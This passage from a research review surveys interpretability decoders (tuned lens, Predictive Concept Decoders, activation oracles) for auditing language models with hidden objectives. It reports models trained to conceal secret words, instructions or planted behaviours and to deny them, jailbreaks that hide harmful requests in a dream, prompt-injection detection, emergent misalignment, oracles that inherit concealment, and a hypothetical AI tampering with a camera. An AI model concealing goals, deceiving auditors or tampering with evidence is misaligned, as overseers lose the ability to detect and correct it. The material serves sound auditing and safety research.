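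To check whether the lens and the model use the same information, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then erased each one from the model itself. At one layer of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. However, erasing even the directions that barely affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. Effects this small can matter, because ignoring the hidden objective in the toy system made a difference of only 0.006 bits.

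A decoder trained on outputs can still reveal information missing from a particular output. When the researchers showed three models worked examples with wrong answers, the models' final accuracy on a new question fell to chance. The lens decoded more accurate answers from an earlier layer. It could presumably do this because similar activations had led to matching outputs elsewhere in its training data, much as the monkey decoder could detect plans that the monkeys later dropped.

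Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input. They recorded how predictions developed across layers on normal prompts, then flagged prompts where the pattern was unusual. This worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the middle layer's activations were, did at least as well on eight of the nine, so the result is weak evidence for the value of decoding predictions.

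The tuned lens covers only the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a related method, the Jacobian lens, that also covers later tokens. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a model trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick".

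Averaging makes the effects of rare objectives look small. In the toy system, the average effect of $v$ would be a thousandth of its effect when the trigger is on.

### How a Predictive Concept Decoder works

A Predictive Concept Decoder has an encoder that compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and a decoder that generates text from the list. Huang and colleagues built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

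Training starts with 48 consecutive tokens of web text, split into three runs of 16. Llama reads the first two runs, and the researchers record its activations at layer 15, about halfway through the model, for each token in the second. The encoder compares each activation $a$ with 32,768 learned directions, one per concept. It keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero and turns the result back into a list of 4,096 numbers:

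$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b).$$

The decoder starts as a copy of Llama and learns through a LoRA add-on. It receives the 16 compressed activations in place of words and never sees the text they came from. It then predicts the third run of tokens, $s_1$ to $s_{16}$, one at a time, with the correct earlier tokens of that run in view. The loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,a'_1,\dots,a'_{16}\big).$$

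The encoder and decoder train together, so the loss can fall because the encoder passes on more useful concepts or because the decoder gets better at reading them. The main version trained on 72 million tokens.

Without an extra loss term, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any top 16. The researchers added a term that pulls unused concepts towards activations they almost match, which kept over 90% in use. A concept counts as unused if it hasn't appeared for a million tokens, so this term may reassign a concept that stands for something very rare.

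The concepts start without names. To describe one, a separate language model reads passages where the concept is most active and writes a short summary, such as mentions of "jeans" or "denim". Another model uses the summary to predict where the concept will be active, and the concept is scored as more interpretable when those predictions are better.

In a second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about assumptions Llama had made about its users. In one example, a system message says that the user is a woman, the user asks about brain fog, and the decoder is asked which gender the assistant assumes. The decoder receives concepts only from the user's message, so Llama must have carried the information forward from the system message. The researchers kept gender and age out of training. After 36 million tokens of first-stage training, the decoder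 did about as well on these attributes as LatentQA, a similar decoder without a bottleneck.

The labels for this stage came from Llama's behaviour. The dataset includes a conversation only if Llama's answers to several questions fit the assumed attribute. This makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes beliefs that Llama holds but doesn't reveal, which are closer to what an auditor of hidden objectives looks for.

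### Does good prediction imply understanding?

Many interpretability tasks have outcomes that researchers can check, such as what a model does next. Huang and colleagues argue that an assistant that predicts these outcomes correctly "has necessarily learned something true about the model's internal structure", so "its competence implies understanding". If so, researchers could improve the assistant with more data and computing power, and would not have to label the model's internal states by hand.

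The argument works for tasks that an assistant can't do without information about the model. But the toy decoder that reads only $u$ shows that this information may not include the objective.

Using web text as the target makes the problem worse. Let $c$ be the passage so far, $s$ the words that follow and $o$ the subject model's objective. People wrote $s$ without consulting the model, so

$$p(s \mid c, o) = p(s \mid c),$$

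and a decoder that knows the passage gains nothing by also knowing the objective. Suppose one copy of Llama promotes vouchers whenever it gives travel advice, and another doesn't. Both read the same web pages, and the same words follow. A decoder that had the passage would have no reason to learn the difference. In the toy system, by contrast, reading $v$ at least helped when the trigger fired.

The decoder gets information about the passage only through the encoder's concepts, so it might use a trace of the objective as a clue to the topic. For example, the first copy's activations might change whenever a passage mentions flights. But such a trace lowers the loss only through what it reveals about the passage.

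The most direct way to predict the next words is to know the ones just before them, and the bottleneck has plenty of room to pass these on. There are about $2^{196}$ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, so the choice can carry up to 196 bits per token, while identifying one token in Llama's vocabulary takes about 17. The linear encoder probably can't use all of that capacity, but many of its concepts stand for particular words, such as "purse" or the name "Luis". This training therefore rewards input recovery, at least in its first stage.

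The first stage also leaves out the assistant's replies. The researchers present each web passage to Llama as if a user had written it, so the encoder learns only from Llama's activations while processing user text. If an objective becomes active only when Llama generates a reply, the encoder's training may never include it.

The best argument for the method relies on transfer from web text to Llama's own aims. To predict web text, the decoder has to learn what thousands of directions in Llama's activations mean. If Llama represents its own aim of selling a voucher the same way it represents a salesperson's aim in a story, the decoder could name that aim even though doing so never lowered its loss. This transfer is plausible, but predicting web text well doesn't show that it happens.

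Training the decoder to match Llama's own output probabilities, instead of to predict web text, would tie the target to the model. Huang and colleagues expected this to improve the results, but it did slightly worse because the concepts stopped improving earlier. They compared the two targets using 18 million training tokens and judged the concepts by how interpretable they were and how well they tracked facts about users. Neither measure tests for hidden objectives, so web text could produce more readable concepts and still be worse for an audit.

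Predictive Concept Decoders suggests other training tasks, such as rewarding an assistant for finding neurons whose removal changes a described behaviour. This would reward the assistant for knowing what the model uses to produce the behaviour, but someone would first have to describe the behaviour and find prompts that produce it.

### Hints, jailbreaks and injected concepts

Huang and colleagues tested their decoder on several cases in which Llama's own account was missing or false.

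In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama for the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers, which it did not know. They then added each correct answer to the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut" and told Llama to pretend it had worked the answer out. Llama then answered correctly, so it had clearly used the hint. When asked whether it had taken any shortcuts, Llama tended to invent a clever method for computing primes.

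The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. It worked best without the bottleneck, slightly outperforming LatentQA. With 16 concepts per token, it had some success, but only after training on 72 million tokens.

These answers were correct about something Llama had concealed, but the hint was in the message whose activations the decoder received. One of the decoder's replies mentioned "a top-secret shortcut" and the advice to pretend, both taken from the prompt. A useful control would be to give the same kind of hint for the fifth prime number, which Llama can surely name without help. If the decoder still reported a shortcut, it would be describing the prompt and not how Llama got its answer.

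The researchers also studied jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information it would normally withhold. They applied three kinds of attack to 50 harmful actions and kept the attempts that worked. They then gave the decoder activations from the prompt, without Llama's response, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. They counted an answer as showing awareness if it explicitly named the harmful action.

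On average, the decoder did better than both LatentQA and Llama itself. Its clearest success was on attacks that hid the request in a dream, where it named the action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. On the most complicated attack, removing the bottleneck more than tripled its success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out relevant information. The scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because the researchers tried three wordings of the question and reported the best one for each method and attack.

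The prompt specified the harmful action, so these results show that the decoder can pick out an important topic among distractions, but not that Llama recognised what it was doing. With its bottleneck removed, the Predictive Concept Decoder has the same design as the LatentQA decoder and was trained on the same data, yet it still did better. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with a bottleneck made it focus on more specific concepts.

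Input recovery can't explain the results of the injection experiment, because the text did not contain the answer. For each of 58 concepts, such as trumpets and betrayal, the researchers generated two similar short passages, only one of which hinted at the concept. They took the difference between the two passages' activations as a direction for the concept and added it to Llama's activations while the model read the message "Hi." They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts.

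The decoder named the injected concept outright much more often than LatentQA or Llama did, although it had never been trained on altered activations. After "Fibonacci" was injected, one reply discussed the Fibonacci sequence and the golden ratio. Other replies missed the concept, including one that described a virtual assistant after "dog" was injected. With 58 concepts, random guesses would rarely be right, so the decoder was evidently using information from the activations.

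This partly supports transfer. The injected directions came from passages about the concepts, so the decoder had to recognise the kind of activity that reading about trumpets produces. An aim trained into a model's weights might produce different activity. The experiment also didn't test whether Llama used the injected concept.

### What output-trained dictionaries leave out

The encoder and its dictionary of concepts closely resemble a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used to study a truth probe. The main difference is that a standard sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation rather than to help predict upcoming text. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same web text. With fewer than 36 million tokens, their encoder's concepts were more interpretable. With more data, sparse autoencoders that used 50 concepts per token overtook it, largely because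 the encoder's scores levelled off.

To find out why, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders differently, putting each rebuilt activation back into Llama and penalising any change in its output probabilities. These autoencoders also levelled off, whether the researchers compared probabilities for the current tokens or for the ones that followed.

The output-based versions also had lower recall. Huang and colleagues measured recall by checking how well the best single concept in the dictionary could separate the values of a user attribute, such as marital status. Recall for the autoencoders trained on outputs got worse as the training data grew. The researchers suggest that matching outputs may be too easy a task to provide much training signal.

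The toy system behaves the same way once a decoder has learned $u$. A user's marital status probably has little effect on the next few words of most web pages, but it can still account for some of the variance in activations.

When the researchers used their best sparse autoencoder as a fixed encoder, the decoder answered questions about users poorly, despite the autoencoder's better coverage. The autoencoder's concepts were more useful for direct inspection. In the injection experiment, they matched the injected concept more often than the Predictive Concept Decoder's own concepts did. An auditor may therefore want one dictionary to feed the decoder and another to inspect by hand.

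Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had already compared these targets in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model whose activations have 768 numbers. They objected that standard sparse autoencoders can devote their limited capacity to patterns in the data that the network hardly uses. The table compares three dictionaries for one layer. Replacing the real activations with any dictionary's output raises GPT-2's prediction loss, normally about 3.14, by a similar amount.

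| Training target | Concepts active per token | Concepts in use overall | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The dictionary trained only on outputs preserved GPT-2's predictions about as well as the one trained on reconstruction, with 60% fewer active concepts per token. This makes it more useful for finding out what usually drives a model's behaviour.

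A later layer has a close counterpart to the toy system's blind spot. Activations there vary most along one direction, mainly because the first token of each text has an extreme value. The reconstruction-trained dictionary kept this direction and had a cluster of 593 concepts that pointed partly away from it. The dictionary trained on outputs and later activations had 2 concepts in that cluster. For tokens after the first, the correlation between the original and rebuilt values along the direction was 0.262.

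Braun and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 uses the information. For every token but the first, they replaced the value along this direction with a value from another text. The distance $D$ between the old and new output probabilities was 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions they tested. Output-based training had thus dropped a prominent signal that had little effect on GPT-2's predictions for ordinary text.

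The same training would drop an objective for the same reason, although nothing suggests that this direction is related to one. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on the training data. By that definition, an objective is unimportant if its trigger is absent from the data.

Their results also count against a strong reading of "competence implies understanding". The dictionary trained only on outputs reproduced GPT-2's predictions, but the activations in later layers differed considerably from the originals, so the network may have reached similar predictions through different computations. Retraining from another random start produced quite different concepts, the same kind of ambiguity as in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding later activations to the training target made the concepts much more consistent between runs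 and brought those activations closer to the originals.

### Legal liability and the number 9.11

Huang and colleagues report two surprising explanations that their decoder produced for Llama's behavior, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other.

When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. The researchers gave the decoder activations from 50 such requests and asked, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half the time, the decoder mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts the encoder had passed to the decoder had a description that included "legal or formal contexts" and "circumstances of responsibility".

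*Predictive Concept Decoders* treats this match as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's activations, because the descriptions came from a separate process. The descriptions do make it less likely that the decoder invented the theme. But the decoder's only information about Llama was the list of concepts, so if the list included a concept related to legal responsibility, it is unsurprising that the decoder mentioned liability. The question may also have prompted this answer, since liability is an obvious concern for an assistant to have on its own behalf.

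The concept is also vague. Its description begins with "tokens like '.'" and ends with references to future events, so it might be active for all sorts of sentences. Finding it among the most active concepts for 96% of refused requests would mean little if the same were true of 90% of harmless ones. If the figure for harmless requests were 5%, the concept would at least be related to the refused ones, but it could simply reflect that they were about crimes. The researchers did not suppress the concept to see whether Llama would still refuse, and they acknowledge that it is hard to test why a refusal occurred.

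The other claim concerns a well-known mistake that Llama often makes, saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. This would explain the error, since 11 September comes after 9 September.

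On its own, this evidence is no better than the evidence about liability. The question was again leading, and a decoder that had recovered only "9.11" from the activations might well have given an answer about dates. But in 2024, Meng and colleagues had found date-related neurons that contributed to these errors, and suppressing those neurons improved Llama's answers. Llama therefore does use information about dates when it makes the mistake, however the decoder arrived at its answer.

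Researchers could run a similar experiment on refusals by suppressing the legal concept and, separately, an equally active concept unrelated to law. If Llama refused less often only when the legal concept was suppressed, that concept would probably be contributing to the refusals. It might still represent danger in general, so the researchers would also need to compare requests that are dangerous but legal with requests that are illegal but harmless.

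## Activation oracles questioned about planted secrets

In most of Huang and colleagues' tests, the answer was in text that Llama had just read. To find out whether a decoder can detect something that exists only in a model's weights, researchers use planted models, which they have trained to have a known secret or objective. Karvonen and colleagues ran five tests on planted models in work they presented at ICML 2026. They make their decoder, the activation oracle, by copying the model as it was before the secret was planted and finetuning the copy (training it further) to answer plain-language questions about activations.

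### How researchers train and question an oracle

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this kind of question-answering in 2024 and called it LatentQA. Earlier LatentQA decoders covered narrow subjects, such as a model's system prompt or its assumptions about a user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted one decoder that could answer almost any question, including kinds absent from its training.

Suppose an auditor has three activations from layer 18 of the airline assistant. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then three question marks as placeholders, then a question such as "Is the assistant trying to sell something?" At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own processing, the software adds one of the assistant's activations, $v_i$, to the oracle's activation, $h_i$:

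$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The fraction rescales the inserted activation to the length of the one already there, so activations from any layer are inserted at the same strength. The oracle then writes an answer as any language model would. Because rescaling discards the original length, when researchers insert the difference between two models' activations, a tiny difference has the same strength as a huge one. The oracle's answer therefore cannot indicate how much a model has changed.

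The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text just before or just after the tokens that the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true or a sentence is in the past tense. The other 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues and concern the contents of the assistant's system prompt, such as the tone it specifies. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took about 10 hours on a single graphics processor.

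Predicting nearby text makes up most of the training because it needs no labels. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, compares this task to the pretraining of ordinary language models. The oracle sees only activations, without the passage that would make the task easy, so it has to learn what the activations contain. In a controlled comparison, one oracle trained on 400,000 labelled questions and another on 400,000 examples, 60% of which were text prediction. The second did better on most tests despite seeing far fewer labelled questions, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did best overall.

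The drawback is that this task rewards input recovery, as the first stage of Huang and colleagues' training does. Predicting the preceding words is input recovery by definition. The system-prompt questions have a similar weakness, because a language model wrote the answers after reading the system prompt, so an oracle can answer them by reconstructing the prompt.

### Secret words, users and instructions

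Three of the tests use models with planted secrets that Cywiński and colleagues built in 2025. In the first, 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B play a guessing game. Each gives hints about its own secret word, such as "moon", but never says it, and the word does not appear in its training data. The researchers told each model to reveal its word, collected its activations as it processed that demand, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internal state.

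Other versions of Gemma answer as though every user were a man, or every user a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle had to reply "Male" or "Female", so guessing would be right half the time. The full oracle did at least as well as every earlier method. A version trained only on system-prompt questions scored 91% with the best learning rate, which controls the size of training steps, but only 65% with the second best. The full oracle was less sensitive to the learning rate, which is a practical advantage because an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't check which rate works.

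In the third test, a Llama model follows instructions that it does not reveal. The prompt gives these instructions in base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The oracle recovered them 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier tool that reads internal states. However, a method that used only prompts did better than both. It had the Llama model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words like "The secret is".

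Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of these tests and used a separate set of prompts to pick the better one. They also found that in the word game, a single activation from just before the model's reply worked noticeably better than activations from the whole prompt, while in the other tests the whole prompt worked better. An auditor of an unknown model has no scores to guide these choices.

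### Facts about invented people

For the fourth test, the researchers invented 100 people and gave each a name and six attributes, such as a country and a favourite food. They shuffled the attributes so that a person's name would give no clue to them. They finetuned models on 500 short biographies and interviews per person. An oracle received activations from a sentence that gave only the person's name and had to answer questions such as what the person's favourite food was.

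Average accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for the full oracle. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%, but the extra training data made no clear difference. These figures are low, though it is unclear how high accuracy could go. In related work, linear probes reached only 25%. The finetuned models themselves answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, so they may not store the facts in a form that is easy to read.

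This test at least rules out the simplest form of input recovery, because even perfectly reconstructing the sentence would yield only a name, which does not determine the food.

### Models trained to give bad advice

In the fifth test, the researchers asked the oracles what finetuning had changed. They had trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Such training sometimes causes emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects, for example by recommending self-harm.

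The researchers gave each finetuned model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's, inserted the difference into the oracle and asked the oracle what was happening in the text. The oracle had never been trained on such differences. An investigator agent, a language model that can question other models on its own, read ten of the oracle's answers, talked to both models and wrote a hypothesis, which another model graded from 1 to 5.

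The average grade was about 2, the same as for an older tool that needed tuning for each model, and slightly better than for agents that could only chat. A 2 means that the agent identified the general topic of the finetuning, such as finance, but did not notice anything wrong with it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that higher grades may not have been possible, because only one of the six models showed much emergent misalignment. That seems too generous, because the models still gave bad advice within their own subject, and an agent could earn a 3 by naming the topic and hinting that something about it was off.

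### Where an objective was at stake

The tests on invented people and on gender concern facts, although a model's belief about the user's gender shapes its replies. The word-game models have an objective, which is to lead the user to a word without saying it. In one published example the oracle described both the goal and the word, but the 21% figure is based only on whether it named the word. The coded instructions come closest to a hidden objective, since the model follows and conceals them, but they are in the prompt. The models that give bad advice have a harmful tendency in their weights, and under the usual grading the oracle got credit for naming the subject matter of that tendency.

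None of the five scores therefore shows how often an oracle can name a goal that exists only in the weights. *Telling FIBS* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It collected activations from models that were denying a planted goal and asked an oracle a forced-choice question about those activations. But choosing among given answers is easier than naming a goal that nobody has suggested.

### Why a planted secret may be easier to read

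Planting a secret can leave traces that ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted secrets in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and the original it was trained from on 10,000 unrelated web texts, averaged the differences between their activations over the first five tokens, and turned the averages into words. One model had been trained to love cats using only number sequences, as in the subliminal learning experiments, and its words included "cat" and "kitty".

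Averaging over many texts can make a faint trace of finetuning visible. Suppose finetuning shifts the activations by 1 unit in some direction on every text, while other differences between the two models vary randomly with a spread of 20 units. The shift is too small to detect in a single text. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, to 0.2 units, which makes the shift easy to detect. As with the Jacobian lens, averaging would still hide a shift that occurs only with a rare trigger.

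An investigator agent with access to these averages identified the broad subject of the finetuning for 91% of the planted models, after sending at most five prompts to each. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39% with 50 prompts. The first agent still identified the subject for 82% when it sent no prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. When they removed the shift, the three models they tested got worse at predicting the finetuning texts, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary web text. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the finetuning data was enough to make the agents fail, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. The broad finetuning that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left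 little or no trace.

Karvonen and colleagues knew of this problem. The training data was 90% ordinary chat for their word-game and gender models and 50% for the models that give bad advice, which makes it less likely that the oracle merely picked up a constant theme. But these models still differ from their originals in only a few ways, while ordinary training changes a model in thousands. An objective that developed gradually might also have no clean "before" model to subtract. Tests on planted models can't show whether such an objective would be harder to read. It might not be, since an aim that guides a model through many tasks could have a stronger representation than a word from one game.

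### What auditors get from an oracle

A tool's output can contain the right evidence and still not help the person or agent using it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each planted with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Some behaviours are aims, such as making users emotionally attached, and others are habits, such as inventing citations. An investigator agent chatted with each model, with or without one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

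With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model at all. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the planted model then continued as plain text outside the chat format. Oracles were among the two best tools that use the model's internal state, but the value of such tools depended on how researchers had trained the model:

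- They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. There, the five tools that use the internal state raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.
- On models that had learned from sample conversations, with the same weaker training, success was about 34% with or without them.
- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by nearly 4 percentage points on average.

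With a model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 14 of 16 with an oracle, though two tools that only used prompts did slightly better. No tool that uses the internal state helped with another model, which gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The oracle's answers came from 50 general prompts, which probably never triggered that behaviour, and an oracle can't report what is absent from the activations it receives. When the model instead wrote messages from imaginary users, some of them claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in most runs.

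The benchmark may understate what an oracle can do. The agent received a fixed set of answers to one standard question, asked at every token of the 50 prompts, and could not choose its own prompts or follow up on a promising answer. Sheshadri and colleagues report that some oracle answers were too general or noisy to guide an investigation. Agents with other tools often followed false leads or failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. A better investigator might avoid these mistakes.

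### Newer oracles

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often guesses wrongly and, because it wasn't trained to express doubt, answers even with little evidence. Anthropic adds that an oracle won't reveal what nobody thinks to ask about, and may infer conclusions that the subject model never reached. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that oracles gave confident but false answers when researchers pressed for detail.

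In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix these faults and built AObench, a set of 11 tests, to measure progress. The tests include finding the secret word, predicting whether a model is about to revise its reasoning, and noticing sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The original training method scored 0.244 and the improved one 0.435, both adjusted for chance.

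The largest single gain, to 0.310, came from replacing the system-prompt questions. The researchers had a language model split the subject model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second, which the oracle had to answer from activations in the first. They told the language model to write questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This rewards the oracle for predicting the subject model's later reasoning, much as the monkey decoder learned to predict upcoming reaches.

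Another change replaced web text with text the subject model had written. In principle this ties the target to the model's own aims, but it raised the score by only about 0.03. The choice of target may matter more than this gain suggests, because few of the tests concern hidden aims and the subject model's reasoning was disproportionately about mathematics.

Feeding in five neighbouring layers instead of one, and inserting the activations at double strength, raised a combined score for avoiding false statements from 68.8% to 84.6%. The starting score was measured after the new questions had made answers more specific. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that oracles still hallucinate frequently. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

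Some apparent failures came from how researchers read the answers. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only 50% of the time, because it tended to say "no" to everything. But when a random sycophantic reply was compared with a random honest one, the oracle gave "yes" a relatively higher score for the sycophantic reply 83% of the time. An auditor with enough known examples of both kinds could use these scores by choosing a cutoff for "yes". For a hidden objective, those examples would again have to come from models with planted objectives.

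Auditors can also ask the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those were right. An auditor using this method would get no answer in the other 80.6%.

### Oracles that inherit the secret

An oracle's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong if it makes the same error every time. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles that started from models without the secret. An auditor who suspects a finished model may not have an earlier version, and might train an oracle from that model instead.

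*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles on versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. An oracle trained from a model that hid "leaf" was worse at finding "leaf" than one trained from the original model, but it could still find the words other models hid. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the same kind of oracle missed "leaf" but found "moon", so the failure was not caused by the model's activations as a whole.

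The oracle encoded the word but did not report it. A linear probe could recover the word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the finetuning in its middle layers partly restored correct answers. The failing oracles usually answered with high confidence, so an auditor could not have relied on low confidence to spot the problem.

This is direct evidence that a decoder copied from a subject model can inherit its tendency to conceal. The effect may be unusually strong in this case because the researchers trained the models specifically not to say one word. Concealment might not carry over in the same way when a model merely leaves an objective unmentioned. Building the decoder from an earlier version of the model avoids the problem only if that version did not already have the objective, and an auditor may have no way to check that.

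## Do the answers come from the activations?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a risk of training a decoder only on questions whose answers people can check. The decoder may learn to output what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, whatever the model's internal state contains.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still look fine, but to predict it correctly, the AI must have represented the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

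The developers therefore add a reporter, a decoder that takes in this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on break-ins simple enough for people to be sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. A "direct translator" converts the AI's internal account of events into human terms. A "human simulator" extracts only the actions and the video from the state and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera undetectably, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

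Both reporters have the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to select the honest one. Human labelling errors make this worse. If 1% of the labels for 10,000 questions are wrong, a perfect direct translator will disagree with 100 labels, while a perfect human simulator will match them all.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough for them to reject this one. They did not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. An activation oracle is close to a human simulator if it recovers the subject model's input and answers as any reader of that input would, and researchers can test whether this happens.

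### A reader with no activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) checks whether decoders need the activations to do well on existing tests. It examines a LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes, a method that requires no training. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a copy of the model and prompts the copy to put that activation into words. In a typical question, the subject model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the decoder has to name the country's currency.

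The text-only baseline was an ordinary copy of the model, given the text and the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.64 across six kinds of question, the same as the LatentQA decoder, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral, a model of similar size, the baseline averaged 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The baseline did this well even though the scoring favoured the decoders. An answer had to appear within the first 20 tokens, which penalised the wordier baseline, and Patchscopes made one attempt for each layer of the model and got credit if any of them was right.

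We can't tell from these scores whether the decoders used the activations, because the questions can be answered from the text and general knowledge. For example, anyone who reads "United States" and knows about currencies can answer "dollar".

To test whether a decoder could work this way in practice, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They then gave an ordinary Llama the reconstructed text and the question. With text reconstructed from every token's activations, it again averaged 0.64. Reconstructions from a single activation were worse, but Llama still averaged 0.31 with them. Patchscopes scored about 0.10 when it also had a single attempt from that layer. Recovering the input is therefore enough to explain most of what these decoders achieved, although a decoder might reach the same answers in another way.

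### Facts that only one model has learned

A better test uses facts that the subject model has learned and the decoder has not. Li and colleagues created one such test, PersonaQA. They finetuned the subject model, but not the decoder, on biographies of invented people that give each person six attributes. Karvonen and colleagues later tested their oracles on people from PersonaQA.

The test has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the stereotypes that a person's name suggests, while in the shuffled version they do not. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are both made up, so general knowledge does not help. The table averages Llama's results over the six attributes.

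| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA decoder's accuracy fell from 33% to almost zero when the names no longer hinted at the attributes, which suggests that it had been guessing from the names rather than reading the subject model's knowledge. Patchscopes still scored 12%, mainly because it gets many attempts and there are few popular sports and board games to choose from. When decoders received activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. For example, if the subject model had learned that a man with a Japanese name came from Brazil, a decoder was more likely to answer "Japan" than "Brazil".

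The zeros in the fantasy version are weaker evidence than they look, because a decoder that had not been trained on an invented country's name would have had to spell it from an activation, which is difficult. The reverse experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained a decoder on the fantasy biographies and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them. Those activations should not have contained the biographical facts, yet the LatentQA decoder gave the "correct" attributes 27% of the time on average. When Llama had been trained on the biographies too, a similar decoder did so 24% of the time. Guessing explains some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the subject model's knowledge made no visible difference.

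Li and colleagues tested only small models, mostly on questions with short factual answers, and they still consider these methods promising. The activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues later built beat an untrained copy on the shuffled facts. Broader training therefore seems to help a decoder read facts it does not share with the target model, though not reliably.

### The trial of the Qwen3 oracles

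*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models. The researchers wanted to rule out answers that came from recovering the input text or from the oracle's own knowledge.

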